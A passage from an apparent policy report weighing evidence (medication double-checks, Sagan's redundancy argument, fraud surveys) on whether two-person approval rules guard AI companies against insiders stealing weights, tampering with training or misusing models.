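Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara reviewed the research on double-checking medicines in 2012 and found 16 studies, which they considered too little evidence to support or reject the practice. In the one trial that compared error rates, nurses on wards for older patients made 2.98 errors per thousand doses when working alone and 2.12 when working in pairs. That is a 29% reduction, or about one error prevented for every 1,160 doses.

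In a 2020 review of 13 studies, Koyama and colleagues similarly found insufficient evidence that checking by two nurses led to fewer errors or less harm than checking by one. In the studies that measured compliance, nurses carried out the required double check between 52% and 97% of the time. Only three studies distinguished between checks that the second nurse did independently and checks where the first nurse told the second what to expect.

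In a study published in 2021, Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medication at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked compared the doses with the patients' records.

| What happened when the rule required a double-check | Doses |
|---|---|
| Second nurse checked independently | 36 (1.0%) |
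| First nurse shared information that could influence the check | 3,296 (92.5%) |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 (6.5%) |

Where double-checking was required, it made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. When nurses chose to do an optional check, the odds were 29% lower. This may be because people check more carefully when they see a reason to, or because the nurses who chose to check were more careful in general.

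The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to test properly whether they work. It does show that people rarely check independently, even when a child's safety depends on it and they have nothing to hide. At an AI company, an engineer who says "this is just the weekly backup" influences her approver in the same way. The approver should look up the file and its destination in the system's own record before reading the explanation.

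A small trial by Douglass and colleagues (2018) tested whether a second nurse helps catch planted drug errors. The researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to check drugs singly or together in a simulation. With one nurse checking, 54% caught a wrong vial and 9% caught a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. With two, the figures rose to 100% and 33%. The second nurse helped, but two-thirds of the pairs checking together still missed the dosing error, which took calculation to detect.

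This resembles the earlier results for code review. A second person is good at noticing the wrong item but much worse at noticing a subtle mistake in the right one, and a saboteur would choose the subtle mistake.

An AI company could run this kind of trial on its own approvals by sending its approvers harmless test requests. For each request, it would randomly choose whether to show the requester's explanation at once or hide it until the approver had written down what the request would do. With about 118 test requests in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong approvals from 30% to 15%. A large company could complete this trial within a year, but not one that waited for real thefts.

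### When extra guards reduce security

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, has argued that adding people can make a dangerous facility less secure. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he considered proposals to hire more guards for nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and described three ways this might backfire.

Each new guard might be an insider. To illustrate when this matters, suppose a site faces a 1% chance of an outside attack each year. Each guard independently has a 50% chance of stopping the attack, and a 0.1% chance of being dishonest and able to steal material alone.

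| | Five guards | Ten guards |
|---|---|---|
| Successful outside attack | 0.01 × 0.5⁵ = 0.03% | 0.01 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.001% |
| At least one dishonest guard | 1 − 0.999⁵ = 0.50% | 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 1.00% |

Five guards already stop nearly all outside attacks, so adding five more provides very little extra protection and doubles the risk from insiders. The extra five could be worthwhile if attacks were much more likely or the guards were less capable.

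Guards may also do less because they expect others to act. In July 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores enriched uranium. According to the Energy Department's inspector general, guards heard them hammering on the building and assumed it was maintenance work. The guards dismissed a warning, but this does not prove that fewer guards would have responded better.

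Finally, an organisation that feels safer may take more risks, and this could easily happen with two-person approval. In the earlier example, 20 people who can act alone create a 2.0% yearly chance of misuse. If the company introduces approvals and feels safe enough to extend access to 200 people, with approvers who pass 30% of bad requests, the chance more than triples to 6.7%.

Researchers who study organisations with unusually good safety records, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, have disputed Sagan's argument. They credit overlapping checks with part of that success. Todd La Porte, a leader of this group, had replied in 1994 to Sagan's earlier book on nuclear accidents, objecting that his colleagues had described how such organisations achieve reliability but had not claimed that their methods would prevent every accident. However, the group's evidence concerns accidents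 in settings such as an aircraft carrier's deck, where staff are not trying to defeat the checks.

In Michael Ting's 2003 model of government agencies, duplicating work can help a superior whose agencies do not share her goals, but it helps less if one of them already does. Duplication can also fail because each agency leaves the work to the other.

The best reply to Sagan's point about insiders is that separation of duties differs from hiring more guards. Any guard in the table above can steal alone, so each new one adds a risk, but a dishonest approver under a two-person rule also needs a dishonest requester. Sagan's objection applies again if approvers gain powers of their own, such as standing access to the weights for judging requests. A company should therefore let approvers see what a request would do without letting them carry it out. Sagan's points about shirking and overconfidence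 apply fully to two-person approval, and the hospital study suggests that shirking is common.

### How well the evidence transfers

None of this evidence transfers directly to AI companies, and how useful it is depends on the harm. The table ranks each kind of evidence from 1, the most useful, to 5. The ranks are judgements about how closely the situations match and how well each study was designed.

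| Evidence | Theft | Tampering | Unauthorised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud examiners' cases | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Medication checks | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Experiments with pairs | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley research | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sagan's argument | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fraud cases are the most useful evidence on theft because they concern real employees who deliberately took something from an employer. More than half the thefts of assets other than cash involved several people, so collusion is worth planning for. But the typical fraud lasted 12 months, so an organisation could limit its losses by discovering it sooner, whereas a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once. The data on nurses is the next most useful because it bears on whether an approver would notice a bad transfer before it happened.

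For tampering, the medication studies are the best guide, especially alongside the code review experiments. In both, a second person examines a specific piece of work and either finds the fault or misses it. As with code review, accidental mistakes are probably easier to catch than sabotage. The fraud cases are less useful here because ACFE counts only frauds committed for personal enrichment, which excludes a researcher who sabotages a training run out of resentment.

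The evidence is weakest for unauthorised use of an unrestricted model. This most resembles a fraud in which an employee misuses access over many months, and discovering that kind of fraud depends heavily on colleagues. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. But someone who questions a model alone at her desk gives her colleagues little to notice. The hospital studies help less, because a nurse can check a dose against a prescription, while a person reading a tester's log often has no written plan to check it against.
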